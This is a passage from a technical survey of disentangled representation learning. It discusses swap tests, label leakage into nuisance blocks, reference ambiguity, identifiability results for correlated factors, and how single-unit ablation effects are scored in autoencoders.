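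They applied the method to a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's error rate of 29.5% was close to those of standard networks such as VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%). The hybrids looked like the images that supplied the nuisance variables, but all 1,000 logits stayed the same. One could therefore replace the visible object with almost anything without changing the classifier's prediction.

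This swap test clearly fails on preservation. The classifier still classifies normal images well, using only the logits. So one block of the code can determine the prediction while another determines the visible content, even when the encoder and decoder are exact inverses. On MNIST, a new classifier trained on the nuisance variables had a test error of 0.34%, compared with 0.39% for the logits, so either block was enough to identify the digit almost every time.

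Jacobsen and colleagues trace this to the standard classification loss, cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. Their argument uses mutual information, written I(y; z), which is the amount by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about the label y. Because F is invertible, the code contains all the information in the image x, and this splits into two parts:

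I(y; x) = I(y; logits) + I(y; nuisance variables | logits)

Training with cross-entropy increases the first part. Once the logits determine the label, the second part is zero because the nuisance variables add nothing new. They can still hold a complete second copy of the label, and the loss does not penalize this copy. This happens in toy codes A and C, where the factor t amounts to one bit and each block holds that bit.

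Their solution, *independence cross-entropy*, adds a second classifier trained to predict the label from the nuisance variables, and trains the network to make that classifier fail. Another term encourages the logits and nuisance variables to be independent. With this training, swaps on MNIST changed a digit's style but not its identity, and the error on normal test images stayed at 0.38%.

The error of a classifier trained on the nuisance variables rose from 0.34% to 27.70%. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that they removed most of the label information, but the classifier was still right 72% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. A code with good swaps and this much leakage looks more like toy code C than the ideal code.

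The new loss made the predictions more robust. In one test, the position of a single added pixel revealed the digit in every training image, but the test images had no such pixel. The invertible network's error on the test images was 57.1% with ordinary cross-entropy and 34.7% with the new loss. When background textures revealed the digit instead, the error fell from 73.7% to 60.0%. Both networks still depended heavily on the planted clue.

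The original failure also occurs in networks that aren't invertible. Jacobsen and colleagues found it in a standard ResNet-152 by gradually adjusting images until their logits approximately matched those of another image. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises later work by Feather and colleagues, in which images adjusted to match a network's deeper layers looked like noise and people classified them at close to chance. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) produced recognisable images by matching several networks at once, which suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network.

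The claim that the inverse loses nothing also needs checking. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues showed in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (2020) that common invertible designs can magnify rounding errors so much that a computer can no longer invert the network. The reconstruction check should therefore come first here too.

### A nuisance block that matches its prior

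Many generative models use a weaker safeguard than an adversary. Training pushes the distribution of nuisance blocks, pooled across all training images, towards a fixed *prior*, usually a standard normal distribution. Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (2026) prove in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* that the nuisance block can still contain information about the class when the match is close, although developers often take a close match as a sign that it contains none.

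A single unit is enough to illustrate Bach and colleagues' Proposition 1. If we cut a standard normal distribution into ten strips of equal probability and label the values in the first strip as digit 0, those in the second as digit 1, and so on, the pooled distribution is still exactly normal, because labeling doesn't move any values. But each value now determines the digit. No measure of the distance between the pooled codes and the prior can reveal this, because that distance is zero. Bach and colleagues describe the construction as deliberately adversarial and don't suggest that trained models look like it.

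The problem matters when the model generates new images. To draw a 3, it samples a task block from the prior for 3s and, independently, a nuisance block from the general prior. This is effectively a swap with a random nuisance block, but during training the decoder received only pairs of blocks from the same image.

Theorem 1 measures the mismatch between the codes that the encoder produces and the codes that this procedure samples. Let T be the task block, N the nuisance block and y the class, with all classes equally common. Let q be the distribution of the encoder's codes and p the prior. KL(q ‖ p) measures how far q is from p, and is zero only if they are the same. The total mismatch M, averaged over the classes, is

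M = KL(q(N) ‖ p(N)) + I(N; y) + E[KL(q(T | y) ‖ p(T | y))] + I(T; N | y)

where E is the average over classes. The four terms are:

1. the mismatch between the pooled nuisance blocks and their prior
2. leakage, the information about the class in the nuisance block
3. the mismatch between each class's task blocks and the prior for that class
4. dependence within a class, where the two blocks vary together among images of the same class

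The proof splits the mismatch M in two steps. Within one class, the mismatch is the dependence between the two blocks plus each block's distance from its own prior. Averaged over the classes, the nuisance block's distance is the sum of leakage and the mismatch between the pooled nuisance blocks and their prior. None of the four resulting terms can be negative, so M is zero only if all four are zero. Matching the pooled distribution to the prior reduces only the pooled mismatch.

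If each toy code has priors that match its blocks, the first and third terms are zero. Codes A and C then have one bit of leakage, because the nuisance block contains t. Code B has no leakage but one bit of dependence within each class, because both blocks contain n. The total is one bit for all three, yet code A generates the wrong t half the time, while B and C always generate the right one. A small M guarantees that the sampled images are distributed much like the model's reconstructions, but a large M does not mean they will be visibly wrong. That depends on the decoder, so Bach and colleagues also ran a swap test.

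The main model, F-CS-WAE, has a task block of 64 units and a nuisance block of 128. On MNIST it looked excellent by the usual measures. Grouping the task blocks into ten clusters recovered the digit 99.15% of the time, the reconstructions were nearly indistinguishable from the originals, and the pooled nuisance blocks closely matched the prior. But a linear probe on the nuisance block identified the digit 100% of the time. When given a digit to generate, the model produced it only 16% of the time, where chance is 10%. Most of the other outputs were clean, legible images of the wrong digit, often an 8.

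Across this model and four others, the probes were right 74% to 100% of the time. The other four models don't divide their codes, so their probes used the entire code, which had to contain information about the digit for the decoder to draw it. The 100% figure is therefore much stronger evidence of leakage than the other figures.

For the swap test, Bach and colleagues used all 90 ordered pairs of different digits and drew 100 pairs of real test images for each. They joined the task block of one image to the nuisance block of the other, using the encoder's means to avoid random noise. A separate classifier, trained only on real images and 99.4% accurate on real test digits, labeled the outputs. In 96.5% of the swaps, the output showed the digit from the image that supplied the nuisance block. Preservation was therefore at most 3.5%, so the model closely matches toy code A.

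One objection is that the decoder never saw such mixed codes in training, so its behaviour on them may be a poor guide to how it normally works. To test this, Bach and colleagues gradually changed the nuisance block from that of an image of the same digit to that of an image of a different digit. The decoded digit changed about 38% of the way along, when the code was still much closer to the training codes than it is in a full swap. They accept that this weakens the objection but does not remove it.

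Using a smaller nuisance block reduced the leak but didn't eliminate it. The probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 92.6% on MNIST, and from 86.9% to 44.0% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. This fits earlier results, in which narrow blocks helped a lot on some data and hardly at all on others.

Bach and colleagues then tried five changes to the training on MNIST to repair this. The dependence score in the table estimates the fourth term of the theorem, and lower is better.

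| Repair | Probe accuracy on the nuisance block | Dependence score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.0037 |
| Match each class's nuisance blocks to the prior | 42.6% | 0.0043 |
| Match classes in the style of an earlier fairness method | 46% | 0.0042 |
| Penalise statistical dependence on the label | 37% | 0.0041 |
| Train against an adversary that predicts the class | 21% | 0.0044 |
| Also penalise dependence within each class | 40% | 0.0016 |

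The adversary removed the most leakage, although a more flexible probe might recover more than the linear one did. None of the four repairs aimed only at leakage reduced the dependence within classes, which supports the theorem that separates the two. Most of these figures come from single training runs, but the dependence scores showed the same pattern over five runs on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

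On MNIST, matching each class to the prior raised the share of correctly generated digits from 16% to 66%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the share of swaps in which the class followed the nuisance block from 68.8% to 38.5%. The share in which the class followed the task block rose from 4.2% to still only 20.0%. In many of the remaining swaps, the output apparently belonged to neither image's class. The model's own classifier assigned the classes in the CIFAR-10 swaps, so they are weaker evidence than the MNIST result.

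Two other repairs need no retraining. The first draws the nuisance block from a normal distribution fitted to the requested class, with its spread reduced to a quarter. This raised accuracy from 16% to 97% on MNIST, but only from 9% to 41% on CIFAR-10, where a normal distribution probably describes a class's nuisance blocks poorly. The second reuses nuisance blocks from real images of the requested class, and reached 96% on MNIST and 88% on CIFAR-10.

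These are the best generation results in the study, but digit information still leaks into the nuisance block. The method only ensures that the digit encoded there matches the one the user requested. This is enough to generate a convincing 3, but it doesn't help a user who wants a 3 in the style of a particular 8.

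## When the data cannot settle what the factors are

To draw a 3 in the style of a particular 8, a model needs two clean blocks, and the values in the nuisance block must mean the same thing for both digits. If a value of 0.5 means "leans left" for an 8 and "leans right" for a 3, the swap produces a 3 that leans the wrong way, even though neither block contains information that belongs in the other.

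Szabó and colleagues call this the *reference ambiguity* because each digit, or each type of car in their example, then has its own frame of reference. They prove that a common kind of training data can't rule it out.

### A separate reference for each car

The training data are pairs of images that share the task factor, such as two views of one car, with no viewpoint labels. These pairs are enough to guarantee a correct task block, but not a correct nuisance block. If both images must have the same task block, that block can't depend on the viewpoint, and the decoder can only reconstruct the images if different cars have different task blocks.

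Proposition 1 assumes that at least two values of the nuisance factor are equally likely. Some encoder and decoder then reproduce the distribution of training pairs exactly, although the nuisance block means different things for different cars. To construct them, take two equally likely viewpoints and exchange their codes for half of the cars. The decoder knows from the task block which car it is drawing, so it can undo the exchange. The exchange also leaves the distribution of codes as it was, so the generated pairs match the real ones. (The mapping printed in the proof gives both viewpoints the same code, which would make reconstruction impossible, but exchanging the codes fixes this.)

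Szabó and colleagues also give an example with two cars, c = 0 and c = 1. The viewpoint v is an angle, uniformly distributed between −π and π, and the nuisance block stores

T(v, c) = v(2c − 1)

A model's nuisance block can store the angle v for car 1 and −v for car 0. The stored value is uniformly distributed for both cars, so it cannot be used to tell which car is in the image. But if the nuisance block from a picture of car 1 at +30 degrees is joined to the task block of car 0, the decoder flips the sign of an angle that was never flipped, and draws car 0 at −30 degrees. More data of the same kind would not help, because the proof already assumes that the learner has every image and the true distribution of both factors.

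The equal-probability condition offers some protection when a factor has few values. If 90% of the images show upright digits, exchanging "upright" and "slanted" for half of the digit classes makes the nuisance block mostly +1 for some classes and mostly −1 for others, and a probe could use this to predict the digit. Continuous factors lack this protection because a code can always exchange the 10th percentile of slant with the 90th, the 20th with the 80th and so on, without changing the overall distribution.

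### Toy code D

The toy version, code D, stores t in the task block and the product t × n in the nuisance block. The decoder copies t and multiplies the two blocks to get n, which works because t × t = 1. If A supplies the task block and B the nuisance block, the output's nuisance factor is t_A × t_B × n_B. This equals n_B when A and B have the same t, and −n_B otherwise. The table compares code D with code B, whose decoder ignores the nuisance block.

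| Pairs | Code B | Code D |
|---|---|---|
| Random | preservation 100%, transfer 50% | preservation 100%, transfer 50% |
| Same t, different n | preservation 100%, transfer 0% | preservation 100%, transfer 100% |
| Different t, same n | preservation 100%, transfer 100% | preservation 100%, transfer 0% |
| Both different | preservation 100%, transfer 0% | preservation 100%, transfer 0% |

Pairs that differ in both factors are still the best default, since code D fails on them. But they don't show why it fails, because both codes return A. Pairs with different t and the same n show why, since code D reverses a value that A and B share. Researchers should therefore report transfer scores separately for each combination of task values. A decoder that is always right within a class and always wrong between classes can average 50%, the same as one that ignores the nuisance block.

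Probes for leakage do not distinguish code D from the ideal code. In both codes, the nuisance block predicts t at chance and the task block predicts n at chance. A probe for n on the nuisance block does distinguish them. It scores 100% on the ideal code and 50% on code D, where n can be read only from the two blocks together. A probe on the whole code must be able to multiply to recover n from code D, so a linear probe would fail.

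Realistic outputs are no evidence against the ambiguity. Every swap in code D produces one of the four real inputs, in the right proportions. The discriminator that Szabó and colleagues trained against shortcuts can't detect the problem either, because the hybrid shows the right car from a plausible viewpoint. Re-encoding the output gives back exactly the blocks that went into it, so this check also passes.

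Checking n against a known target in swaps between different task values does catch the ambiguity. *Evaluation of Correctness in Unsupervised Many-to-Many Image Translation* describes similar scores for models that translate images from one domain to another. They measure whether the right attributes stayed and the right ones changed, and whether the model has collapsed to the most frequent values. Checking against a target is straightforward for viewpoint or slant, which have the same meaning for every object, but much harder for handwriting style, because nobody can say exactly what an 8 should look like in the style of a given 3.

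### How often it happens

Szabó and colleagues saw no reference ambiguity on MNIST, or in any of their models of cars on a white background. The ambiguity appeared when they put photographs behind the same cars, although most viewpoints still transferred correctly. They suggest that the more complex images caused it. In a follow-up, *Understanding Degeneracies and Ambiguities in Attribute Transfer* (2018), they proved again that no model can guarantee ideal separation, and called it surprising that trained networks often avoid the ambiguity.

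With ten digits and a balanced two-way slant, the nuisance unit can store either n or −n for each digit, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 codes fit the training pairs equally well. Only two of them use the same convention for every digit. If every code were equally likely, almost every model would mix conventions. Yet swaps between classes usually work, so something about the networks or the way they learn must strongly favour a shared convention, perhaps because one rule for all digits is easier to learn than ten. The photographic backgrounds show that this preference can fail.

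### What theory guarantees

The problem is worse without any labels. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that for any set of independent factors, infinitely many other sets explain the data equally well and mix all the original factors. For example, if a and b are independent standard normal factors, so are the rotated versions (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. A model could just as well use these as its units, and changing either one would then change both a and b.

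The toy world has the same problem. Any two of t, n and t × n are balanced and independent, and any two determine the third. Unlabelled data therefore give no reason to choose t and n as the factors over either of the other pairs. With labels for t, the second factor could still be either n or t × n, and only information about n itself can decide between them.

The theorem shows that no method can work on all possible data, but a method could still succeed on a particular dataset if the data's structure suits the network. Locatello and colleagues tested six existing methods on seven datasets, training more than 12,000 models. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

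Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, worked out what partial labels can guarantee. They divide separation into two properties:

- A block is *consistent* with a factor if fixing the block fixes the factor, whatever the rest of the code does.
- A block is *restricted* to a factor if changing the block changes nothing except that factor.

Consistency and restrictiveness correspond closely to the two halves of a swap test. Preservation requires the task block to be consistent with the task factor, and transfer requires the block to be restricted to that factor, because replacing B's task block with A's must not change B's nuisance factor.

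If the model matches the distribution of the training data exactly, labels for the task factor, or pairs that share it, guarantee consistency but not restriction. In Shu and colleagues' counterexample, one factor is an angle and the others are the coordinates of a point in a disc. The model rotates the point by the angle, and no one can detect this rotation from the data because a uniformly filled disc looks the same after any rotation. Code D has the same structure, but multiplies by t instead of rotating.

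Adding pairs that share the nuisance factor but differ in the task factor resolves the ambiguity. For example, a pair could show two different cars photographed from the same angle. In code D, the nuisance block changes sign between two such images, so a model trained to match that block across each pair would have to abandon the code.

Such pairs are often unavailable, which is one reason to treat a factor as a nuisance. Shu and colleagues extend their theory to nuisance factors that nobody can label or hold constant, but they do so by relaxing the definition so that changing a block may also change the nuisance factor. Code D satisfies this weaker definition, so the extended guarantee doesn't cover transfer.

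The theory also assumes that every factor can be recovered from the image and that the model is invertible. The factors don't have to be independent, but combining guarantees for different factors requires a way to get from any combination of values to any other by changing only some of the factors at each step, without passing through combinations that never occur.

In practice, partial labels often separate factors better than they are guaranteed to. Across 864 models trained on simple 3D scenes, consistency and restriction were strongly correlated, although each model's training data targeted only one of them. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the models' own biases, and think it has led other researchers to credit the labels with separation that they don't guarantee. There are exceptions. Shu and colleagues found a reference ambiguity in one of the trained models that Locatello and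 colleagues had released, where a unit changed only an object's colour but the colour it produced depended on the other units.

### Guarantees without labels for either factor

Many image encoders learn from altered copies of each image, such as crops with distorted colours. Training gives the copies of one image similar codes and spreads the codes of different images apart. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proved that an idealised version of this training recovers the *content*, meaning everything that the alterations never change. The code and the content determine each other, so the code keeps nothing else about the image. This holds even when the content and the style, meaning what the alterations can change, depend on each other.

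The proof has two main steps. First, no part of the code can depend on style, because that part would then differ between some pairs of copies, which the training penalises. Second, the code must keep all the content, because a code that lost some could spread out further by including it. The result covers only the content block, so it is relevant to preservation but not to transfer.

The theorem assumes that the factors are continuous, that a smooth and invertible process turns them into images, and that each style factor has some chance of changing. It also assumes that the encoder has the right number of units and is trained perfectly on unlimited data. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' simulations, an encoder with too many units used the extra ones to encode style.

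A test on rendered 3D objects shows how much the assumptions matter. The object's class should have counted as content under every alteration tested. Yet a probe's accuracy in predicting the class was 42% when the model was trained with colour distortion alone, and 14%, about chance for seven classes, when it was trained with small crops alone. With both alterations, accuracy was 100%. It was also 100% when colours or positions were changed in the renderer instead of in the finished image. Ordinary image alterations can change several factors at once or introduce new ones, so it is hard to predict what they will leave as content.

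Choosing the alterations also decides what the task is. Training on randomly recoloured images makes colour a nuisance factor, whether or not anyone intended it. For this reason, Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care in areas such as medical imaging.

Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, instead define factors by how they affect the image. In the simplest case, each factor controls its own set of pixels and can't be split into smaller factors that do the same. Any model that fits the images and whose units each control a separate set of pixels then recovers the factors, even if the factors are correlated in the data. This approach is more promising for scenes with separate objects than for handwriting, where identity, slant and thickness all affect the same pixels. A weaker version lets the sets overlap as long as none contains another, but it needs further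 conditions.

### Factors that go together

So far, t and n have been independent, but real factors often aren't. For example, Feng and colleagues found that thin 1s are more common than thin 8s. Suppose now that t and n are equal in 90% of inputs, and that each is still +1 half the time.

A swap between random inputs takes t from one and n from the other, so t and n are independent in the correct output. Half of the correct outputs therefore have t ≠ n, a combination that makes up only 10% of the data. Swaps may fail on these outputs because the decoder has had little training on them, rather than because the code mixes the factors.

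The correlation also makes a model more likely to learn code D. t and n are no longer independent, but t and t × n are, because the product is +1 in 90% of inputs whatever the value of t. A requirement that units be independent therefore favours code D over the ideal code. Code D would also do better on a leakage probe, which can predict t from the ideal code's nuisance block 90% of the time, simply because n predicts t, but from code D's nuisance block only 50% of the time.

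Code D is even a reasonable description of such data. Its nuisance unit records whether n has the usual value for this t, so if n is thickness, the unit means "normal for this digit" instead of "thick". Joining the nuisance block of a normal 8 to the task block of a 1 then gives a normal 1, which is thinner than the 8. This is wrong if the aim was to keep the same thickness, but arguably right if the aim was an equally typical digit. The tester has to choose between these aims before running the swap, because the data are compatible with both.

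Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved that if the true factors are correlated and the model's prior treats its units as independent, the model can match the data perfectly only by mixing the factors. In their example, foot length and height are correlated, so a model with a separate, independent unit for each would generate too many short people with large feet.

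They then trained 4,260 models to see whether this happens in practice. In one set of 3D scenes, they made the object's size and the viewing angle increase together. They scored how hard each pair of factors was to separate, with higher scores meaning more mixing.

| Correlation between size and angle | Size and angle | Median of other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
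| Weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The effect was much smaller on two other datasets, where the strongest correlation gave 0.17 compared with 0.13 on one and 0.20 compared with 0.16 on the other. Averaging the scores over all the factors could hide the problem entirely.

In the best-scoring model for the strong correlation, one unit moved size and angle together, and another moved them away from their usual relationship. The second unit resembles t × n in the toy world. Swapping either unit between two images would change both factors, although the model could still reconstruct combinations absent from its training data.

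With 100 labelled images, a linear correction to the two mixed units removed much of the mixing, reducing the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels reduced it only slightly further, to 0.15. The linear correction could fail for factors with no natural order, such as colour. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor worked better and often separated the factors perfectly, even though the pairs followed the same correlation as the rest of the data. This fits Shu and colleagues' theory, in which holding the other factors fixed supplies the missing information.

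Roth and colleagues (2023) later relaxed the requirement that units be independent, requiring only that every combination of their values be possible. In the correlated toy world, the ideal code and code D both meet this condition, so it removes the preference for code D but doesn't rule code D out.

### What counts as separation when factors are dependent

Correlation also makes it harder to separate task factors from nuisance factors. If 8s are usually thicker than 1s, thickness helps to identify a smudged digit, and a model that ignores it loses some accuracy. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that style can be useful in this way, but that relying on content alone is best if the style might change adversarially. Thickness is still a nuisance factor in the sense that thickening a 1 doesn't turn it into an 8. We can't learn this from how often thick 8s occur, because it concerns what happens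 when someone changes the thickness.

A block can also contain information about another factor without being faulty. In one of von Kügelgen and colleagues' simulations, style depended on content. The learned block recovered the content almost perfectly, as the theorem predicts, yet a probe on it could still explain 80% of the variation in style. This didn't require the block to store style separately, because content alone predicted most of it.

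Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, propose a measure that allows for this. In their example, a unit that records the shape of a fruit inevitably carries information about its colour, since most bananas are yellow. They accept this as long as the unit tells us nothing more about the image once we know the shape. For a unit Z, a factor Y and an input X, they define

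minimality = I(Z; Y) / I(Z; X)

sufficiency = I(Z; Y) / I(Y; X)

Minimality is the share of a unit's information that is about the factor, and sufficiency is the share of the information about the factor that the unit captures. In the correlated toy world, the ideal nuisance unit scores 1 on both measures for n, although it also carries 0.53 bits about t. Code D's nuisance unit scores 0 on both, because t × n alone carries no information about n. These measures therefore correctly rank the ideal code above code D, whereas the leakage probe ranks code D higher.

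Almudévar and Ortega tested this on artificial codes with four factors. When each unit matched one factor perfectly, their scores stayed at 1 however strongly the factors depended on each other, while several established scores fell below their maximum. They also trained 36 encoders on each of three datasets. Sufficiency consistently tracked how accurately a classifier could predict a factor from one unit and 1,000 examples. Minimality tracked how little a unit changed when other factors changed. Many of the older scores became less reliable as the correlations grew, or were poor guides even before that.

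The new scores need labels for the factors, and the method for estimating the scores doesn't suit blocks with many units. The scores also penalise a unit less for mixing factors when those factors are more dependent. Almudévar and Ortega intend this, because when shape and colour are closely tied, most of what a unit mixing them stores is about shape anyway. If every banana were yellow and every strawberry red, a unit for shape and a unit for colour would be identical. Both would score 1 for either factor, and we would need an exception, such as a yellow strawberry, to tell them apart.

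## How single-unit ablation is run and scored

Single-unit ablation also works on codes that nobody has divided into blocks. For unit i, the steps are:

1. Encode an input and decode its code unchanged, which gives the plain reconstruction.
2. Replace the value of unit i, keep the other units as they are, and decode again.
3. Have the judge identify every factor in both outputs.
4. Repeat over many inputs, then move on to the next unit.

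The experimenter has to compare the ablated output with the plain reconstruction, because the decoder makes errors even when no unit is ablated. If the decoder blurs thin strokes, the judge will misread some digits whichever unit is ablated. In a variational autoencoder, both decodings should use the encoder's means, so that sampling noise doesn't affect the comparison.

### The effect table

Let aₖ be the judge's accuracy for factor k on the plain reconstructions, and aₖ(i) its accuracy after the ablation of unit i. The *effect table* has one row per unit and one column per factor, with entries

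E(i, k) = aₖ − aₖ(i)

If each factor has its own unit, every column has exactly one large entry and no row has more than one. A row with two large entries means that the unit affects two factors, and a row of zeros means that ablating the unit affects none of the factors in the table.

*Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (2024) describes a procedure closely related to this table. It varies one unit, decodes and classifies the result, and compares the predictions with those for the unaltered reconstruction. One of the scores counts how many factors changed, which ideally is only one.

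In the toy world, the effect table distinguishes the ideal code from code D, which stores t in the task unit and t × n in the nuisance unit. The entries below are losses in percentage points when a unit's value is replaced with its value from a random input.

| Ablated unit | Ideal code: t | Ideal code: n | Code D: t | Code D: n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task unit | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Nuisance unit | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

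Code D's decoder multiplies the two units to get n, so losing either one reduces n to a guess. The leakage probes missed this.

As with swap scores, the columns can be compared only after adjusting for chance, which can be done by dividing each column by its largest possible loss, the judge's accuracy minus chance. Unequal frequencies can also make a loss look small. If 90% of the digits are upright and the replacement value makes every output upright, the table shows a loss of only 10 points even though slant no longer varies. Measuring accuracy separately for upright and slanted digits and averaging the two correctly shows a fall from 100% to 50%.

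### Necessity and sufficiency

A large entry means that the unit is necessary for the decoder to draw the factor correctly, given the rest of the code, but not that the unit is sufficient. To test sufficiency, the experimenter keeps unit i and replaces all the others. The nuisance unit passes this test for n in the ideal code but fails it in code D, because without the right t the decoder gets n wrong half the time. If a decoder could use either of two copies of a factor, each copy would be sufficient, but neither would be necessary.

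*Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders* (Schwarz, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the sufficiency test from research on fluid flow. The test sets every unit except one to zero, decodes, and measures how much of the flow's energy the output contains. The unit whose output contains the most energy ranks first. The test then keeps that unit and looks for the best second one, and so on.

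### What to put in the unit's place

Setting a unit to zero does not switch it off, because the decoder still receives a number as input, and zero can be a meaningful value.

Suppose we add a third unit g to the ideal toy code. It equals 1 for every input, and the decoder now outputs g × n instead of n. Because g never varies, it carries no information. Yet setting it to zero makes the second output 0 for every input, so the judge can only guess n and its accuracy falls by 50 points. Replacing g with its mean changes nothing, because the mean is 1. The table entry for zero correctly shows that the decoder depends on g being 1, but it would be wrong to conclude that g stores n.

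Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. *Deletion* is the harm from removing the information the unit carried about the input. *Spoofing* is the harm from the replacement value, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in a state it never encountered in training. In their example, a classifier with two possible inputs relies entirely on one component. If the component's information were only removed, a sensible model would give each label a probability of 0.5. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the model is certain of the wrong label, and the loss, which penalises confident mistakes without limit, is infinite.

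They compare four replacement values that can be used on any task:

- zero
- the mean over the dataset
- the value from a randomly chosen input
- the constant that does the least damage, which they call *optimal ablation*

None of these four replacements depends on the current input, so they all delete everything the unit conveyed about it. Any damage beyond the minimum must therefore come from spoofing. The best constant achieves this minimum because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from individual constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member.

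The mean is the best constant if the output is linear in the unit and the loss is squared error. Otherwise it may not be. For example, suppose a unit is 0 for half the inputs and 2 for the other half, and the decoder squares it, so the correct outputs are 0 and 4. The unit's mean is 1, but the best constant is √2, which makes the decoder output 2, halfway between the correct outputs. The table compares this case with the constant unit g.

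| Replacement value | Loss of accuracy for n when g is ablated | Average squared error for the squared unit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50 points | 8 |
| Mean | 0 | 5 |
| Value from a random input | 0 | 8 |
| Least-damage constant | 0 | 4 |

The differences are large in real networks too. Li and Janson ablated the 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, an early language model, one at a time. They measured how much each ablation changed the model's predictions when it completed sentences in which one named person gives something to another. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as setting the component to zero, 33.0% as much as setting it to its mean, and 17.7% as much as using its value from a random input. Most of the damage the usual methods measured on this task was therefore spoofing.

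There is no formula for the best constant in a deep network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding the parts of a network that perform a task, uses the same procedure. Each unit needs its own small optimisation, and the result depends on the dataset and the loss. Optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing entirely either, because every available value may convey some information to the decoder.

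For an effect table, replacing the unit's value with its mean is a reasonable first choice, and replacing it with its value on a random input is a good check. If only zeroing the unit produces an effect, the unit may be another case like g. The value from a random input also has the advantage that the encoder produces it for some input, though perhaps never alongside the other units' current values.

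Replacing a unit's value with the value from another input is the same operation as swapping that unit. Jun, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Disentangled Representations*, call it "latent interchange". Each unit in their model is a vector of 32 numbers, and they show images where exchanging one unit changes the floor colour or the camera angle to that of the other image. The scoring differs in that an effect table records only the loss of the factor's old value, while a swap test also checks whether the new value replaced it.

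### Zero, inactive units and sweeps

In a variational autoencoder, zero is a more natural replacement than in most networks, because training keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. For a unit with mean μ and spread σ, the usual penalty is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

Zero is therefore close to the unit's average value, and the decoder has received many values near it during training. In a plain autoencoder, a unit's values might all lie between 5 and 7, so the decoder would never have received a zero.

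A unit's penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input. The unit is then pure noise, and a well-trained decoder's output does not depend on it, so its row in the effect table is all zeros. Such *inactive units* are often welcome because they suggest how many units are needed to represent the data. If every unit becomes inactive, the decoder's output no longer depends on the code, a failure known as *posterior collapse*.

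It is therefore worth ablating the entire code before testing individual units. *The Latent That Never Was* (2026) does this for a robot-control model, comparing the reconstructions it makes from the encoded code, a randomly sampled code and all zeros. Positive controls check that the method can detect a useful code. Task success alone would not have shown whether the model uses its code. An earlier ablation reported that removing the encoder made the robot worse, but in the new run removing it raised average success on two tasks from 26.0% to 45.2%.

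The penalty can also be a poor guide to which units matter. Schwarz and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder with ten units on a simulated flow past two plates, although two units are enough to describe this flow. Two of the ten clearly changed the output, shifting the flow pattern horizontally or vertically. A third had the second-highest penalty, which suggests that it stored something about the input, but varying it across its whole range hardly changed the decoded flow.

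They found this by *sweeping*, which means moving one unit from its lowest observed value to its highest while holding the other units at their values for one example. They preferred a range to a single value because the output can respond nonlinearly. A sweep shows how a unit can change the output, while ablation measures how much the decoder's accuracy over the dataset depends on that unit. The results can differ a lot. If a unit is 0 for 99% of inputs and adds a hat to the face when it is 1, a sweep will show the hat appearing, but zeroing the unit will change only 1% of outputs.

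### Measuring the effect without a judge

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, measure a unit's effect directly from the pixels. Their *causal effect strength* is

CES(i) = E ‖Dec(z) − Dec(z̃ᵢ)‖²

where z is an input's code, z̃ᵢ is the same code with unit i set to a fixed value, and E is the average over inputs. In practice they sweep the unit from −3 to +3, so the score combines ablation with sweeping. They trained six kinds of autoencoder on five datasets with three random seeds each, 90 runs in all, and gave the models ten units. They count a unit as active if its score is above 1.

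Nearly all units in the five continuous models were active. The main exception was the β-VAE, whose heavier penalty left 8 of 10 units active on one dataset and 7 of 10 on another. In separate runs on dSprites, raising that penalty sixteenfold reduced the average score from 8.1 to 3.1.

The score needs no labels or judge, but it doesn't identify the factor that changed. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that moving a large object and slightly recolouring the whole scene could give the same score. The scale also depends on the images. A plain variational autoencoder averaged 22.8 on colour images of 3D shapes and 3.4 on greyscale photographs of toys, so a threshold of 1 is much stricter for the toys.

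The sixth model, VQ-VAE, has a discrete code. A step called the quantizer replaces each encoder output with the nearest entry in a learned list, and the decoder receives only that entry.

| Dataset | Average CES, five continuous models | Average CES, VQ-VAE | Active units, VQ-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 5.0 to 8.2 | 0.17 | 1 of 10 |
| 3DShapes | 18.8 to 22.9 | 9.4 | 10 of 10 |
| MPI3D | 2.6 to 4.8 | 1.7 | 7 of 10 |
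| CelebA | 14.5 to 15.9 | 2.3 | 10 of 10 |
| SmallNORB | 2.4 to 3.5 | 1.8 | 10 of 10 |

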